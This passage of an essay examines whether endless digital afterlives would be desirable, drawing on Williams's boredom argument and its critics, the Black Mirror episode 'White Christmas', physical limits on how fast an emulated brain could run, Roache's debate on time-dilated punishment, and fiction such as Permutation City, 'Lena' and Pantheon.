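4. If they have entirely new ones, their character will be so different that they have no reason now to want that future life.
5. So nobody has a reason now to live beyond that point.

Williams used "boredom" in an unusual sense. Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die*, explains that someone who is bored in this sense can be surrounded by worthwhile activities, and perhaps even recognise that they are worthwhile, but be unable to care about any of them. A simulated paradise with unlimited entertainment would not necessarily prevent this.

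A case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan illustrates the fourth premise. You are 20 and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about 60 more years, probably happy ones, but it would transform your personality. You would love music you now hate, lose touch with your closest friends and take up projects that now seem bizarre to you. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. That hesitation is understandable, but it doesn't settle the matter, because refusing means giving up decades of happiness. The philosopher Ben Bradley argues that a change of character is irrelevant to someone's self-interest if they remain the same person.

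### Would everyone get bored?

John Martin Fischer, the most prominent critic of the argument, rejects the first premise. He accepts that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A person who has climbed Everest, for example, may not want to do it again. But he thinks other pleasures are repeatable. Someone who would get sick of their favourite song on a loop may enjoy it for life if they play it now and then. According to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer's view is that such pleasures need not run out even in an endless life if people space them out properly.

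Other desires are open-ended. Somebody who wants to read every novel will never finish, because people keep writing new ones. The philosopher Neil Levy says the same of the pursuit of truth and justice. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin also distinguish desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people, such as wanting one's child to enjoy a cookie. Being there for loved ones, the most popular hope in Thornton and colleagues' study of uploading, is a desire about other people.

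Shelly Kagan replies that an open-ended desire can still wear out. After billions of great paintings, the next one would be new but might no longer be engaging. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think it would be absurd to say this about love and friendship. Neither side has much evidence. Williams's example, a woman who gave up after 342 years, is fictional. Fischer's examples show that some pleasures survive decades of repetition, but they are weak evidence for what would happen over 100,000 years.

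Boredom also depends on memory. Christopher Belshaw points out that he would be bored by his twentieth *Hamlet* only if he remembered the other nineteen in some detail. Human memory is poor enough that an immortal could keep rereading the same novels with pleasure. Roy Perrett finds this prospect "nauseating", because a person who forgot their own progress would either never reach a goal or have reached it countless times already. His objection is stronger for achievements than for pleasures. A person can still enjoy a novel they have read and forgotten, but proving a theorem they had already proved and forgotten would not be a new discovery.

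Thaddeus Metz disputes the third premise by imagining that Mother Teresa was bored by every moment of her work with the poor. Her life would still have had meaning, he argues, because she helped so many people. He may be right, but his argument is a less attractive defence of a digital afterlife, where there might be nobody who needed help.

### Does it matter if you change?

The fourth premise looks weaker if the change is slow. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a life to a rope whose threads are projects. No thread runs the whole length, but each overlaps with others, so a woman of 30 can care about the woman she will be at 1,000. This overlap resembles the psychological continuity that many philosophers think preserves a person. David Benatar adds that if Williams's argument were right, small children would have no reason to grow up. A boy who wants to be a professional footballer may find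 the idea of becoming a philosopher baffling, but he still has good reason to want to reach adulthood.

Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. Someone might be horrified to learn that they will gradually become a political extremist over the next few centuries. But this is a reason to avoid certain changes, and Williams needed a reason to reject every complete change. His fourth premise is therefore too strong, though anyone planning to live for thousands of years would have reason to worry about what they might become.

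Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, traces much of the dispute to differences of temperament, which lead people to see personal identity differently. If so, it could be reasonable for some people to want a very long life and for others not to.

### What uploading would change

Since an upload is a program, its operators could enlarge its memory, delete some of its memories, run it more slowly or change what it finds boring. In *Identity, Immortality, Happiness*, the psychologist Edelman (2018) argues that a bigger memory would not solve the problem. He thinks nobody can have all three things in the title. By happiness he means the brief joy of discovering something new, which evolved to make animals explore and fades so that they keep exploring. By identity he means a self built from a lifetime of memories, and by immortality a life many times longer than normal.

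An upload with a fixed amount of memory will eventually fill it if it keeps seeking new experiences. It will then have to delete old experiences, along with the parts of itself that they formed. If it refuses to delete anything, it will have to stop exploring, which might leave it content but would give it little joy. Adding memory avoids the deletions, but then new experiences pile up until the original person is a tiny part of the whole. The only other choice is to die before any of this happens.

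Edelman's conclusion depends heavily on his definition of identity. He counts the forced deletion of memories that matter to the person as a loss of self, but not ordinary forgetting, which an upload could imitate by letting old memories fade. He accepts that his argument does not apply to anyone satisfied with an identity that changes over time, which is the kind Chappell describes with the rope. He also doubts that a digital copy would keep the feeling of being oneself, in which case there would be no self to experience boredom.

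Pausing an upload would do only a limited amount to prevent boredom. If an operator paused an upload for a century between two performances of a song, the upload would hear them one straight after the other, so the pause would not provide the spacing that Fischer's repeatable pleasures require. But other people could write new songs during that century. Running an upload slowly would have a similar effect. At a speed ratio of 0.01, an upload would live through one year while the outside world produced 100 years of books, discoveries and events. This might delay boredom until the distant future, but only because the upload would have experienced so little time by then.

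### Editing boredom away

An operator might instead remove boredom directly. Williams considered a version of this in which an immortal man is content at every moment because he has lost any awareness of other times, interests and possibilities. Edelman says that anyone who changed their own drives in this way would become something other than human. That is a weak objection for an upload, which might not count as human anyway. It matters more whether the edit would help the person or replace them.

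If Beglin is right that boredom is a reaction to having lost one's connection to the world, removing the boredom would not restore that connection. An uploaded musician, for example, might stop caring about music or anything else. Editing her mind so that she wanted to play again would help her, because it would give her back a reason for living. If the edit removed only her boredom, she might sit contentedly beside a piano she had no wish to play. She would suffer less, which is worth something, but she would have no more reason to live than before.

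A third edit might replace her love of music overnight with a passion for golf, which comes closer to replacing her. Chappell's defence of changing character relies on old projects overlapping with new ones, and here they would not overlap. If her interests shifted from music to golf over a century, with friends and memories carrying over, she would have a much better claim to have survived the change.

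It also matters who decides to edit an upload's mind. An upload that asks for help with boredom is doing roughly what people do when they take an antidepressant. But if an upload asks to die and its operator edits it until it stops asking, the operator has removed the request without answering it. The edited upload may sincerely say it is glad to be alive, but that would not show that the person who made the request would have agreed to the edit.

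### Being free to leave

In the New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019), the philosopher A. W. Moore offers readers an elixir of life that is irreversible and rules out suicide. Elina never faced this choice, because she could die by skipping a dose. She lived for more than three centuries and stopped when she had had enough. Her story is therefore a weak argument against taking an elixir like hers, since someone who can stop does not need to know in advance whether they will get bored.

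Samuel Scheffler's argument against immortality also bears mainly on lives that cannot end, as Danaher points out, though Danaher thinks some of it carries over to very long lives. Scheffler thinks that human values depend on time being scarce. Without death, life would have no stages, little would be at risk, and no choice would be urgent because there would always be another chance. Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, reject this argument even for people who cannot die. In their view, people experience time as a continuous flow towards an open future and divide it into stages only when they stop to reflect. Even an immortal could not pursue every project at once, so the order they chose would still give their life a shape.

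Beglin makes the most direct case that the freedom to die matters. He asks whether anyone should permanently give up the ability to die, leaving open whether boredom is inevitable. Even the worst mortal lives end, he notes, but a person who gave up death and then became bored would be stuck in a meaningless existence for ever. He therefore defends Williams's demand for something that makes boredom "unthinkable", which he takes to mean that a person cannot seriously imagine becoming bored. He suspects few people could meet this condition. He rejects permanent unconsciousness as a way out for a bored immortal, because it is very like death and anyone who needs the option has admitted that boredom is a risk.

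Gorman similarly allows that some people might enjoy living for ever but argues that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them, since the only way to find out would be to live far longer than humans do. Pereira and Timmerman object that turning down immortality is also risky, because it could mean missing out on infinite goodness. That objection gives an upload no reason to accept a life with no exit, because its life would be finite anyway and an exit would shorten it only if the upload chose to use it.

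A long and happy life could be good while it lasted, even if the person had no way to end it. But being able to end it affects whether it would be sensible to accept a long life beforehand, without knowing how it would turn out.

An exit also carries a risk, because people sometimes want to die during a crisis that would have passed. Suppose an upload has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending its life for this reason. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A waiting period would prevent some of these deaths, but its length would have to account for how fast the upload runs. For an upload running 1,000 times faster than the outside world, a delay of one month in outside time would last more than 80 years.

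## What happens to the copied minds in "White Christmas", and could it happen?

In "White Christmas", a special of the science-fiction series *Black Mirror*, other people decide how fast a copied mind runs and when it stops. Charlie Brooker wrote the episode, and Channel 4 broadcast it in Britain in December 2014. The episode uses the word "cookie" for both a digital copy of a living person's mind and the egg-shaped device that houses it.

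Both people copied in the episode survive the procedure. Greta goes home from the clinic, and Joe is in a police cell. The episode is therefore about nondestructive copying, not an afterlife. It is still relevant to people who hope to escape death by uploading, because their uploads, like these copies, would depend on whoever ran the machine.

### Greta's copy

Greta is a wealthy woman who rejects a breakfast because the toast is slightly too brown. She has her mind copied so that the copy can run her house exactly as she likes it. The copy remembers lying in the clinic and believes that it is Greta. Matt, who trains copies for a company called Smartelligence, tells it that it is a copy and mutes it when it screams. He gives it a simulated body in a white room that is empty except for a control panel, but the copy refuses to work.

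Matt then turns a dial, and three weeks pass for the copy in a few seconds of his time, according to the plot summary in Fandom's *White Christmas*. It still refuses, so he gives it six months with nothing to do. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Mind Crimes*, a close study of the device's controls, points out that the copy cannot even sleep. When Matt comes back, it is desperate for work. It then makes toast and opens the shutters for a woman who, as Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014) puts it, never gives it "a second thought". Matt says the trick is to break copies without letting them snap completely. The company sells the ones that do snap to the games industry as cannon fodder.

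Greta's copy makes little sense as a product. Sci-fi Interfaces argues that the copy's tastes would soon drift away from Greta's, and that a terrified servant would try to avoid punishment rather than to please. The company has apparently removed the need for sleep, so it could presumably have removed the need for stimulation too. Ordinary software could also make the toast. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would sell such a device, but they don't apply to Joe's copy, because the police wanted something only a copy of Joe could give them.

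### Joe's copy

Joe and Matt seem to have worked together at a snowbound outpost for five years, barely speaking. Over Christmas dinner, Matt tells stories about himself until Joe tells his own. Joe killed his former girlfriend's father with a snow globe, and the little girl he left in the house froze to death when she went out to find help. After Joe confesses, the outpost turns into the father's kitchen and Matt disappears.

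This Joe is a copy. The real one refused to confess, so the police used Matt to get the story from a mind with the same memories. The five years at the outpost took 70 minutes outside. Before leaving for the holiday, an officer sets the copy's time to 1,000 years a minute and puts "I Wish It Could Be Christmas Everyday" on a loop. The copy smashes the radio, but another appears and plays the song louder. The officer asks a colleague whether to turn the copy off, and she tells him to leave it on for Christmas.

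### Why neither copy can get out

The dial makes cruelty easy. Keeping a human prisoner in solitary confinement for six months means feeding and guarding them all that time, but Matt does it to a copy while eating a piece of toast. The dial also leaves almost no time for anyone to intervene. If an inspector discovered after an hour what the officer had done, Joe's copy would already have been alone for 60,000 years.

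The copies are also isolated. Greta's copy can speak only to someone wearing a paired headset, and a different computer voice reads Greta her daily briefing. The copy can adjust her floor temperature but cannot tell her that it is suffering. Joe's copy has nobody to talk to.

Neither copy can escape. Caemeron Crain, writing for the website TV Obsessive, reasons that if Joe's copy cannot even get rid of a radio, it certainly cannot kill itself. The police intend to switch it off after Christmas, so its existence will end, but only when they choose. Until then it is in what Story calls the trap situation. Greta's copy is a less clear case because its work gives it some relief, but it works under the threat of another six months in the empty room.

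The people in charge could end this, but they tell themselves that a copy is only code. Crain notices that the officer's cruelty depends on two conflicting beliefs. He must think the copy can suffer, or tormenting it would be pointless, but he presumably also thinks it doesn't count morally, or he wouldn't do it. Sci-fi Interfaces compares the "just code" excuse to justifying the torture of people because they are "just atoms". That comparison works in the story because the copies are plainly conscious, but nobody knows whether a real upload would be, so people could sincerely make the same excuse.

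### How fast could a copied mind run?

Nobody could make a cookie today, because no known method can scan a living brain in enough detail without harming it. But suppose someone could. The speed ratios in the episode would then be:

| Scene | Time inside | Time outside | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta's copy, first punishment | 3 weeks | 5 to 10 seconds (assumed) | 180,000 to 360,000 |
| Greta's copy, second punishment | 6 months | about 1 minute | about 260,000 |
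| Joe's copy at the outpost | 5 years | 70 minutes | about 38,000 on average |
| Joe's copy, left on | 1,000 years | 1 minute | about 526 million |

The figure for the outpost is an average because Matt is a living man, so he and the copy must have talked at ordinary speed, and the rest of the five years must have passed faster. Or the police could have given the copy false memories of most of that time, which would have taken far less computing.

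The last setting adds up to 1.44 million years a day, and it runs into the speed of light. Suppose the emulation updates the brain in steps of one millisecond, about the length of a spike. At a ratio of 526 million, the machine has to finish each step in 1.9 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Light travels about 0.6 millimetres in that time. A neuron on one side of the machine may depend on a neuron on the other side, so if every step needs one signal to cross the machine, the highest possible ratio is

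R = cτ / L,

where c is the speed of light, τ is the brain time covered by one step and L is the width of the machine. For a machine 15 centimetres wide, about the size of a brain, R is 2 million. At that speed a minute outside would still last nearly four years inside, and Christmas Day would last about 5,500.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- **The size of the machine.** A computer that filled a hall 100 metres wide could reach a ratio of only 3,000, while one half a millimetre wide could reach the officer's setting.
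- **How often distant parts must communicate.** Signals between distant parts of a real brain can take 10 milliseconds or more. If the machine needed to send signals all the way across only once every 10 milliseconds of brain time, the limit would rise tenfold. A chip less than 6 millimetres wide could then reach 526 million, provided that neighbouring parts still updated every 1.9 picoseconds.
- **The speed of the signals.** Signals in wires and optical fibres travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, and switches add further delays, so a real machine would fall short of the limit.

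Some communication between distant parts is unavoidable. *How deep the machine learning can be* (2020) explains that processors simulating neurons move through biological time at different rates, so they have to synchronise periodically to avoid acting on "signals from the future". *Causal Event Networks* (2014) considers packing a brain's parts closer together and connecting them with light, and concludes that there would still be a limit to how much it could be sped up. Beyond that limit, distant parts would have to work with outdated information. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) discusses this problem for hypothetical computers built on an astronomical scale, and suggests that communication delays may determine whether a system is one mind or a loose federation of smaller ones.

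Clock speed would limit today's processors long before the speed of light did. Each clock tick lasts roughly a nanosecond, over 500 times longer than the 1.9 picoseconds available for a whole step of the simulation. Even if a processor could complete a step in one tick, which it can't, simulated time would pass at most 1 million times faster than real time. The Fudan University brain model, which ran 120 times slower than a real brain, would have to run about 63 billion times faster to match the officer's setting.

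Energy is another obstacle. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) lists several physical limits on computing, including Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Schons estimates that a simple model of a human brain needs 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each operation erased a single bit, running the model 526 million times faster would take at least 15 megawatts, which is enough for over ten thousand homes and would instantly destroy a bean-sized chip. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less. With today's processors, reaching that speed would take several hundred times as much power as humanity now uses.

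The officer's setting is therefore probably impossible in anything like a cookie, and certainly could not be left on over Christmas. But the speeds used to break Greta's copy and trick Joe's are well below the 2 million limit, so the speed of light does not rule them out. A copy could also be in danger at much lower speeds. At Moravec's ratio of 1,000, it could spend more than eight years alone while its operator was away for a three-day weekend.

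### Serving a long sentence in a short time

A year before the episode, the philosopher Rebecca Roache described a similar use of uploading in *Enhanced punishment*. A British court had just given life sentences, with a minimum of 30 years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, tortured and killed. Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate" and listed ways technology might make such punishments more severe. The authorities could extend prisoners' lives, slow their sense of time or replace human guards with robots. They could also upload a convict and run the mind a million times faster, so that a 1,000-year sentence would take less than nine hours and a few more hours would allow centuries of rehabilitation.

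Many readers thought Roache was recommending all this, and newspapers reported that she was a scientist developing it. In *The future of punishment*, she replied that she did not endorse any of the methods and was using them to ask what punishment is for. The New Atlantis rejected this defence because she had given detailed reasons for the punishments and only cursory, practical ones against. The criticism has some merit. In her first post, Roache took for granted that retribution was appropriate and suggested that technology could make sentences harsher without making them inhumane, and she later accepted that the post was more emotional than her usual work. But she also expressed "serious doubts" in it that anyone would ever understand personal identity well enough to make uploading a practicable punishment.

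Her question was for retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer some loss in proportion to their crime. Thirty years in a decent prison is a much smaller loss than Daniel's, since nobody would choose his fate over his killers' sentence. In *More cyborg justice*, Roache (2014) thought that pure retributivists would probably have to welcome technology that could close this gap humanely, but said she was not one. She still thought desert had to be central to any system of punishment, partly because it protects people who have done nothing wrong. In a later interview for The Long and Short, *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*, she called desert an idea "I don't think we can get away from".

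One commenter on the original post, David Wallace, pointed out that making prisoners suffer more has never required advanced technology. Whips, racks and starvation diets are already available, and Britain refuses to use them on the principle that such treatment is wrong whatever the prisoner did. He argued that anyone who accepts this principle should also reject a technological equivalent, while anyone who rejects it could use the existing methods. Roache answered that some punishments might be harsher than any current sentence without being inhumane, but it is hard to see how 1,000 years of hard labour could be one of them.

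Luke Davies, in Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argued that these methods would be torture. He was especially worried about a pill, which Roache had also discussed, that would make time seem to pass more slowly. If a prisoner's thoughts sped up while the world did not, he wrote, the prisoner would be confined to those thoughts. Matt does much the same to Greta's copy. An operator could prevent this by also speeding up a simulated world with other people in it, but those people would have to be uploads too, and they would have to agree to spend centuries in a prison.

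In a 2014 interview excerpted by Gizmodo, Roache said that interrogators sometimes use constant or fluctuating light so that people cannot tell what time it is and become more dependent on their questioner. But she had found no prison that used time dilation as a punishment.

Changing how fast time seems to pass could also make punishment kinder. *Altering Prisoners' Sense of Time* (Thiriot, 2017) calls the technology a moral regression, but notes that it might let someone experience a ten-year sentence in two years. At Roache's ratio of a million, an upload could serve ten years in about five minutes. Roache thinks it "quite horrifying" that courts can lock up very young people for the rest of their lives, and a fast sentence would at least leave prisoners time with their families. After a ten-year sentence, however, they would return mentally ten years older to people who had barely noticed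 their absence.

It is uncertain how severe such a sentence would be. Roache notes that many American prisoners on death row appeal for life imprisonment, so a longer sentence is not always worse. In a paper separate from his work on fading qualia, Mogensen (2025) disputes that felt time is the right measure of how much a pain or pleasure matters.

### Should a copy be punished for the original's crime?

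The officer's treatment of Joe's copy would be hard to justify even as an official sentence. It cannot protect the public, because a mind sealed in a cookie is no danger to anyone, and the police could simply pause it. Sped-up sentences in general do little to protect the public, since Roache's prisoner would experience ten years in custody but be released after five minutes. The treatment cannot reform the copy, which will go mad long before anyone returns. It might deter other criminals if they knew about it and cared what happened to their copies, but the officer does it privately. Some theorists think punishment should express society's condemnation to the wrongdoer, but a copy that has gone mad cannot understand that condemnation.

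This leaves retribution, which depends on whether the copy deserves punishment for what Joe did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the common view that people are responsible for a past action only if they are the same person who performed it. Under most theories of identity, the copy would then not be responsible, because the real Joe is alive in his cell. The copy remembers the killing and feels guilty about it, but it did not exist when the old man died.

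Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, gives an argument that could make the copy punishable anyway. His version of the divided-brain case starts with a murderer, whose two hemispheres end up in separate people, Lefty and Righty. Suppose the murderer deserved a certain amount of punishment, X. The argument then runs:

1. If only Lefty had survived, he would have been the murderer and would have deserved X.
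2. The mere existence of another person cannot change how much punishment Lefty deserves.
3. So Lefty deserves X even though Righty also survives.
4. By the same reasoning, Righty deserves X too.
5. The total punishment deserved is now 2X, although nobody has committed another crime.

Someone who thinks desert requires identity will reject the second step, since whether Lefty is the murderer may depend on whether Righty exists. Pummer replies that this makes desert depend on a technicality. *There's No Need to Rethink Desert* disputes what Pummer later concludes about people who merge, but agrees that Lefty and Righty both deserve X for the same single act.

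The argument applies to Joe's copy only if the copy would have been Joe had the scan destroyed his brain. People who think destructive uploading kills the original can therefore ignore it. But if the person survives, the argument implies that each copy would deserve a full sentence, even if the police made a thousand in an afternoon. The total amount of deserved suffering would then depend on how many copies the police made. That seems a good reason to doubt that a copy inherits the whole punishment, or that anyone deserves to suffer in this sense.

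Even if the copy did inherit Joe's guilt, it would deserve the same punishment as Joe himself. If that were 30 years in prison, the copy would have served all of it 1.8 seconds after the officer turned the dial.

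## How do other stories imagine digital afterlives and the ways out?

The copied minds in "White Christmas" cannot leave, and nobody in charge cares. Other writers have given uploads kinder operators, more power or a way out, and some have shown how a way out could fail.

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) is about rich people who survive death as software and a man who experiments on copies of himself. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), governments send the dead to virtual hells. *Black Mirror* returned to uploading in "San Junipero" (2016), about a virtual beach town for the old and the dead, and "Black Museum" (2017), about copied minds in a roadside exhibition. "Lena" (2021), a short story by the British programmer Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, is about a scanned brain that anybody can put to work. Two television series, the comedy *Upload* (2020–2025) and the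 animated drama *Pantheon* (2022–2023), follow people whose minds run on a company's computers.

| Work | Who runs the system? | Can an upload leave or die? | Can someone copy it? | Who controls its time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Permutation City* | Contractors, for whoever pays | Usually, but one man's original disables the option | Yes | Whoever pays for the computing |
| *Surface Detail* | Governments, on rented machines | Almost never | Yes | The operators |
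| "San Junipero" | A company, TCKR Systems | Yes, whenever they like | The episode doesn't say | The company, which also rations living visitors' time |
| "Black Museum" | A husband, then a showman | No | Yes, as souvenirs | Whoever holds the device |
| *Upload* | A company, Horizen | Yes, but the company keeps backups | Yes | The company, according to the tariff |
| "Lena" | Anyone with the file | No | Yes, without limit | Whoever is running it |
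| *Pantheon* | Two companies, later the uploads themselves | At first only by escaping | Yes | At first the companies, later the uploads |

### Exits that somebody else can close

*Permutation City* opens with Paul Durham waking up in a virtual apartment. He is the fifth "Copy", Egan's word for an upload, that the living Durham has made of himself. The first four ended their lives within 15 minutes of waking, and this one soon decides to do the same. He selects a cartoon figure with a parachute from a menu, straps on the parachute that appears and pulls the lever, which comes off in his hand. Inside the pack, he finds a note from the original Durham, who has paid someone to disable the exit because he cannot afford another scan.

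The Copy is horrified partly because he remembers being the man who removed the exit. He would never have agreed to the scan without an exit as a last resort. But once the scan was over, the original had nothing to fear from the Copy's future, and he could tell himself that removing the exit was only self-discipline. The scene is a good reason not to rely on the original person to protect an upload. People usually look after their future selves because they will have to live with the results, but after branching, the original no longer has that reason to look after the Copy.

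The law doesn't help the Copy either. Software must include the option to "bale out", but Egan makes this a purely technical standard, unrelated to the rights of Copies, who are not legally human. The Copy considers cutting his wrists with a kitchen knife, but he expects that the original would let him die and then run the file again without the knife. The original has already rerun the earlier Copies hundreds of times while looking for a way to stop them from quitting. So the first four Copies could end an instance, but they never had a complete exit. Vanderbeke (2024) warns in *The Digital Hereafter* that any upload might be in the same position.

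The prologue also contains some evidence in favor of a waiting period. After a shower, a late breakfast and some virtual sunshine, the Copy is no longer sure he wants to die. If the lever had worked, he would have died because of a panic that was already passing.

In "Black Museum", a law meant to protect uploaded minds from murder keeps one of them trapped. Carrie is in a coma after a van hits her, and a technology salesman, Rolo Haynes, offers to move her consciousness into her husband's head. There she can see everything her husband does but control nothing. He soon gets tired of her comments and pauses her for months at a time. Eventually Haynes puts her in a toy monkey that can say only that it loves you or that it needs a hug, and her son loses interest in it. As TV Obsessive points out, copied minds have human rights by the time Haynes tells the story, so it is illegal to delete her.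 She is still in the toy, which is now an exhibit in his museum.

### Files that nobody can recall

The museum's main attraction is a hologram of Clayton Leigh, a prisoner who signed over the rights to his mind before his execution so that his family would receive the profits. Visitors can pull a lever to electrocute him again, and each takes home a keyring containing a copy of him in endless agony. Leigh was probably innocent, and his daughter Nish comes to the museum for revenge. She kills Haynes, ends her father's suffering in the hologram by turning the current up too far, and drives away with a copy of Haynes screaming in another keyring. She cannot do anything about the keyrings that visitors have already taken home.

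TV Obsessive asks whether viewers who cheered at this would also approve of depriving other criminals of their rights. Friedman-Nathan, in *Paratext of Dystopia*, argues that the episode's stories within stories are meant to make viewers consider their own responsibility. That is a fair reading, since Haynes's customers and the programme's audience both come to watch somebody suffer.

In "Lena", people put copies of an uploaded mind to work without any sadistic intent. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first brain scan that a computer could run. Miguel Acevedo, a neuroscientist, volunteered for the scan. Early users asked his permission, but the file leaked, and American courts ruled that he had no right to control it. By the time of the article, his copies have lived more than 152 billion years in total, mostly doing dull office work. Acevedo was in a good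 mood on the day of the scan, so each copy wakes up excited and willing to help. When a copy tires or despairs, its user can discard it and start a fresh one from the same file.

This is almost the opposite of what happens to Joe's copy in "White Christmas". An instance of Acevedo may last only days or weeks, so few suffer for very long, but there are huge numbers of them and nobody can stop the next one from starting. The original man eventually wanted every copy deleted but had no way to do it.

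qntm later wrote an essay saying that the story wasn't about uploading, which led to a discussion on the website MetaFilter, *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022). One commenter put it this way: "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not." Another explained that the title refers to Lenna Forsén, a model whose photograph researchers used to test image-processing software without her consent, and later against her explicit wishes. Her case shows how hard it is to withdraw a file that a whole profession finds useful. A photograph cannot suffer, though, so researchers had less reason to stop than they would have with a mind.

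Theft would be another way to lose control. In Richard K. Morgan's Takeshi Kovacs novels, which begin with *Altered Carbon*, people carry an implant that records their mind. Prisco (2012) writes in *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* that the worst fate in that world is for a sadist to get hold of a pirated recording and torture thousands of copies of its owner. Prisco would like his own upload to have strong encryption, a location finder and a self-erase function. Encryption might help, because a thief could not run a file they could not read. A self-erase function is less reassuring, because anyone able to edit the file could remove it, as Durham did.

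Even refusing to be scanned might not prevent someone from making a digital copy of you. In Egan's story "A Kidnapping" (1995), criminals demand a ransom from a man for a digital copy of his wife, which they have built from his memories of her. His wife is safe and has never been scanned. The copy would not count as an emulation, for the same reason that a chatbot trained on a diary does not, but he cannot bear the thought of it suffering and pays them to stop running it.

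### Customers, workers and the damned

*Upload* is much gentler. Nathan Brown dies after a car crash, and his wealthy girlfriend pays for him to live in Lakeview, a virtual resort that looks like a grand hotel and charges extra for nearly everything. Residents on the cheapest plan get two gigabytes of data a month, and when they run out, they freeze until the next month begins. Freezing is painless, but they miss most of what happens to everyone else. Nathan's bigger problem is that his girlfriend controls the account, so he could lose his afterlife if he leaves her. Vanderbeke sees the series as a story about ownership and the dependence that follows from it.

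How fast people live in *Permutation City* also depends on money. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, explains that even the wealthiest Copies run 17 times slower than living people, while poorer ones have to meet in "slow clubs" where time passes even more slowly. A living relative who slowed down to spend an afternoon with one of the wealthiest Copies would lose about half a week, so most families send videos. Sometimes a weather-control project buys all the available computing power, and the Copies stop until it has finished.

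*Black Mirror* took up the same idea in "Common People" (2025). A company saves a teacher with a brain tumour by running part of her mind on its servers and transmitting it back to her head for a monthly fee. It then introduces more expensive plans and makes hers worse. She starts reciting advertisements mid-conversation and falls unconscious outside the coverage area. When her husband can no longer afford an upgrade, she asks him to kill her, which he can do without the company's permission because, unlike an upload, she still has a body.

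These stories describe a more plausible threat than Haynes's museum. A company can treat its customers badly without hating them if they can't cancel or switch to a competitor. The first season of *Pantheon* goes further by making uploaded people work. David Kim, a dying programmer, agrees to a destructive scan, and his employer tells his family that it failed while secretly using his mind. At a rival company, the engineer Vinod Chanda goes behind his boss's back, so the boss has him kidnapped and uploaded. Chanda then solves problems for the company at a virtual desk. The company keeps wiping his memory, so he believes each day is an ordinary day at work. A button that let him end his life would be useless, because he doesn't know that he has died.

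Defenders of the hells in *Surface Detail* say that people behave better if they expect punishment after death, so societies without a supernatural hell should build one. Two academics, Prin and Chay, secretly enter their own civilization's hell to prove that it exists. Prin gets out and testifies, but Chay is left behind and loses hope so completely that torturing her becomes pointless. The demon in charge sends her to live a long, quiet life in a virtual convent, then brings her back once she has something to lose. He later lets her give one inmate a day a real death, which makes her the most sought-after being in hell.

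Banks's defenders of hell have a weak case even on their own terms, because deterrence depends on what living people believe. A convincing fake would frighten them as much as the real thing, and a secret hell would frighten no one. More worryingly, Banks suggests that a government could contract out its hell. Most of the hells run on hardware hidden beneath a rich businessman's estate, out of sight of the societies that use them. The inmates cannot free themselves and are released only when a fleet of warships destroys the machines.

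### Afterlives people might choose

Gizmodo calls "San Junipero" hopeful, which is rare for *Black Mirror*. Yorkie has been paralysed since her early twenties, and Kelly is dying of cancer. They meet in San Junipero, a simulated town where everyone is young and can visit whichever decade they like. According to the Black Mirror Wiki's *San Junipero*, living visitors are allowed only five hours a week. Refinery29 (2016) recounts Kelly's estimate that 80 or 85 per cent of the full-time residents are dead. Yorkie chooses to die and move there for good.

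Kelly refuses at first. Her husband turned the town down because their daughter had died before it existed, and she doesn't want to go where he would not. She also asks, as TV Obsessive (2018) puts it, why anyone would spend forever in a place where nothing matters. She has seen the residents who gather at a club called the Quagmire and will try anything to feel something. Their condition is close to what Bernard Williams meant by boredom. Yorkie answers that the town is not a trap, because residents can remove themselves whenever they want. The public survey by Thornton and colleagues did not include this kind of open-ended life among its options. Kelly eventually joins her.

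The exit makes the town much less frightening. Without it, the Quagmire would be a small hell inside a paradise. But Yorkie's assurance depends on TCKR Systems, the company that runs the town. At the end of the episode, a robot at the company tends the two women's uploaded minds (Srbinovski, 2019) while the song "Heaven Is a Place on Earth" plays. The viewer never learns what would happen if TCKR went bankrupt or changed its terms.

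Overthinking It's *San Junipero is a Place on Earth* raises a worse possibility, that the dead residents have no experiences at all. Kelly and Yorkie would then have given up whatever life they had left for nothing. A commenter on the article adds that even the company couldn't find out whether this is true.

*Pantheon* becomes more hopeful in its second season. The uploads fight a war, governments start to regulate the data centres, and 20 years later many people are uploading by choice. Centuries after that, the heroine runs billions of simulated worlds. The uploads are safer by then mainly because they no longer depend on a company that can switch them off or reset them.

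Uploads can still suffer when nobody outside controls them. In the second half of *Permutation City*, a group of Copies move to a universe of their own that nobody outside can interrupt. One of them, Thomas Riemann, feels so guilty about a past crime that he relives it over and over, each time cutting a mark into his virtual body, which always heals. Farnell notes that Riemann compares this to being cast into hell, although he has no jailer. Another Copy, a later version of Durham, has had enough of living and rewrites himself into somebody who only inherits his memories. Farnell reads the novel as suggesting that only a finite life is bearable. A few unhappy characters can't support such a broad conclusion, but Riemann does show that an upload could need help as well as freedom.

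### How much fiction can show

Ed Finn's introduction to *Dark Futures* (2017), a story collection from Arizona State University, describes warning people of the hazards ahead as one of science fiction's most important roles. Fiction suits this role because a single coherent story can serve as a counterexample, showing that a safeguard has a gap. Durham's parachute shows how a self-destruct button could fail to protect uploads, and Carrie's story shows how a law against deleting them could fail too. *Permutation City* featured disabled exits, forced scans and rationed computing in 1994, and Vanderbeke observes that the promises and warnings have hardly changed in the decades since.

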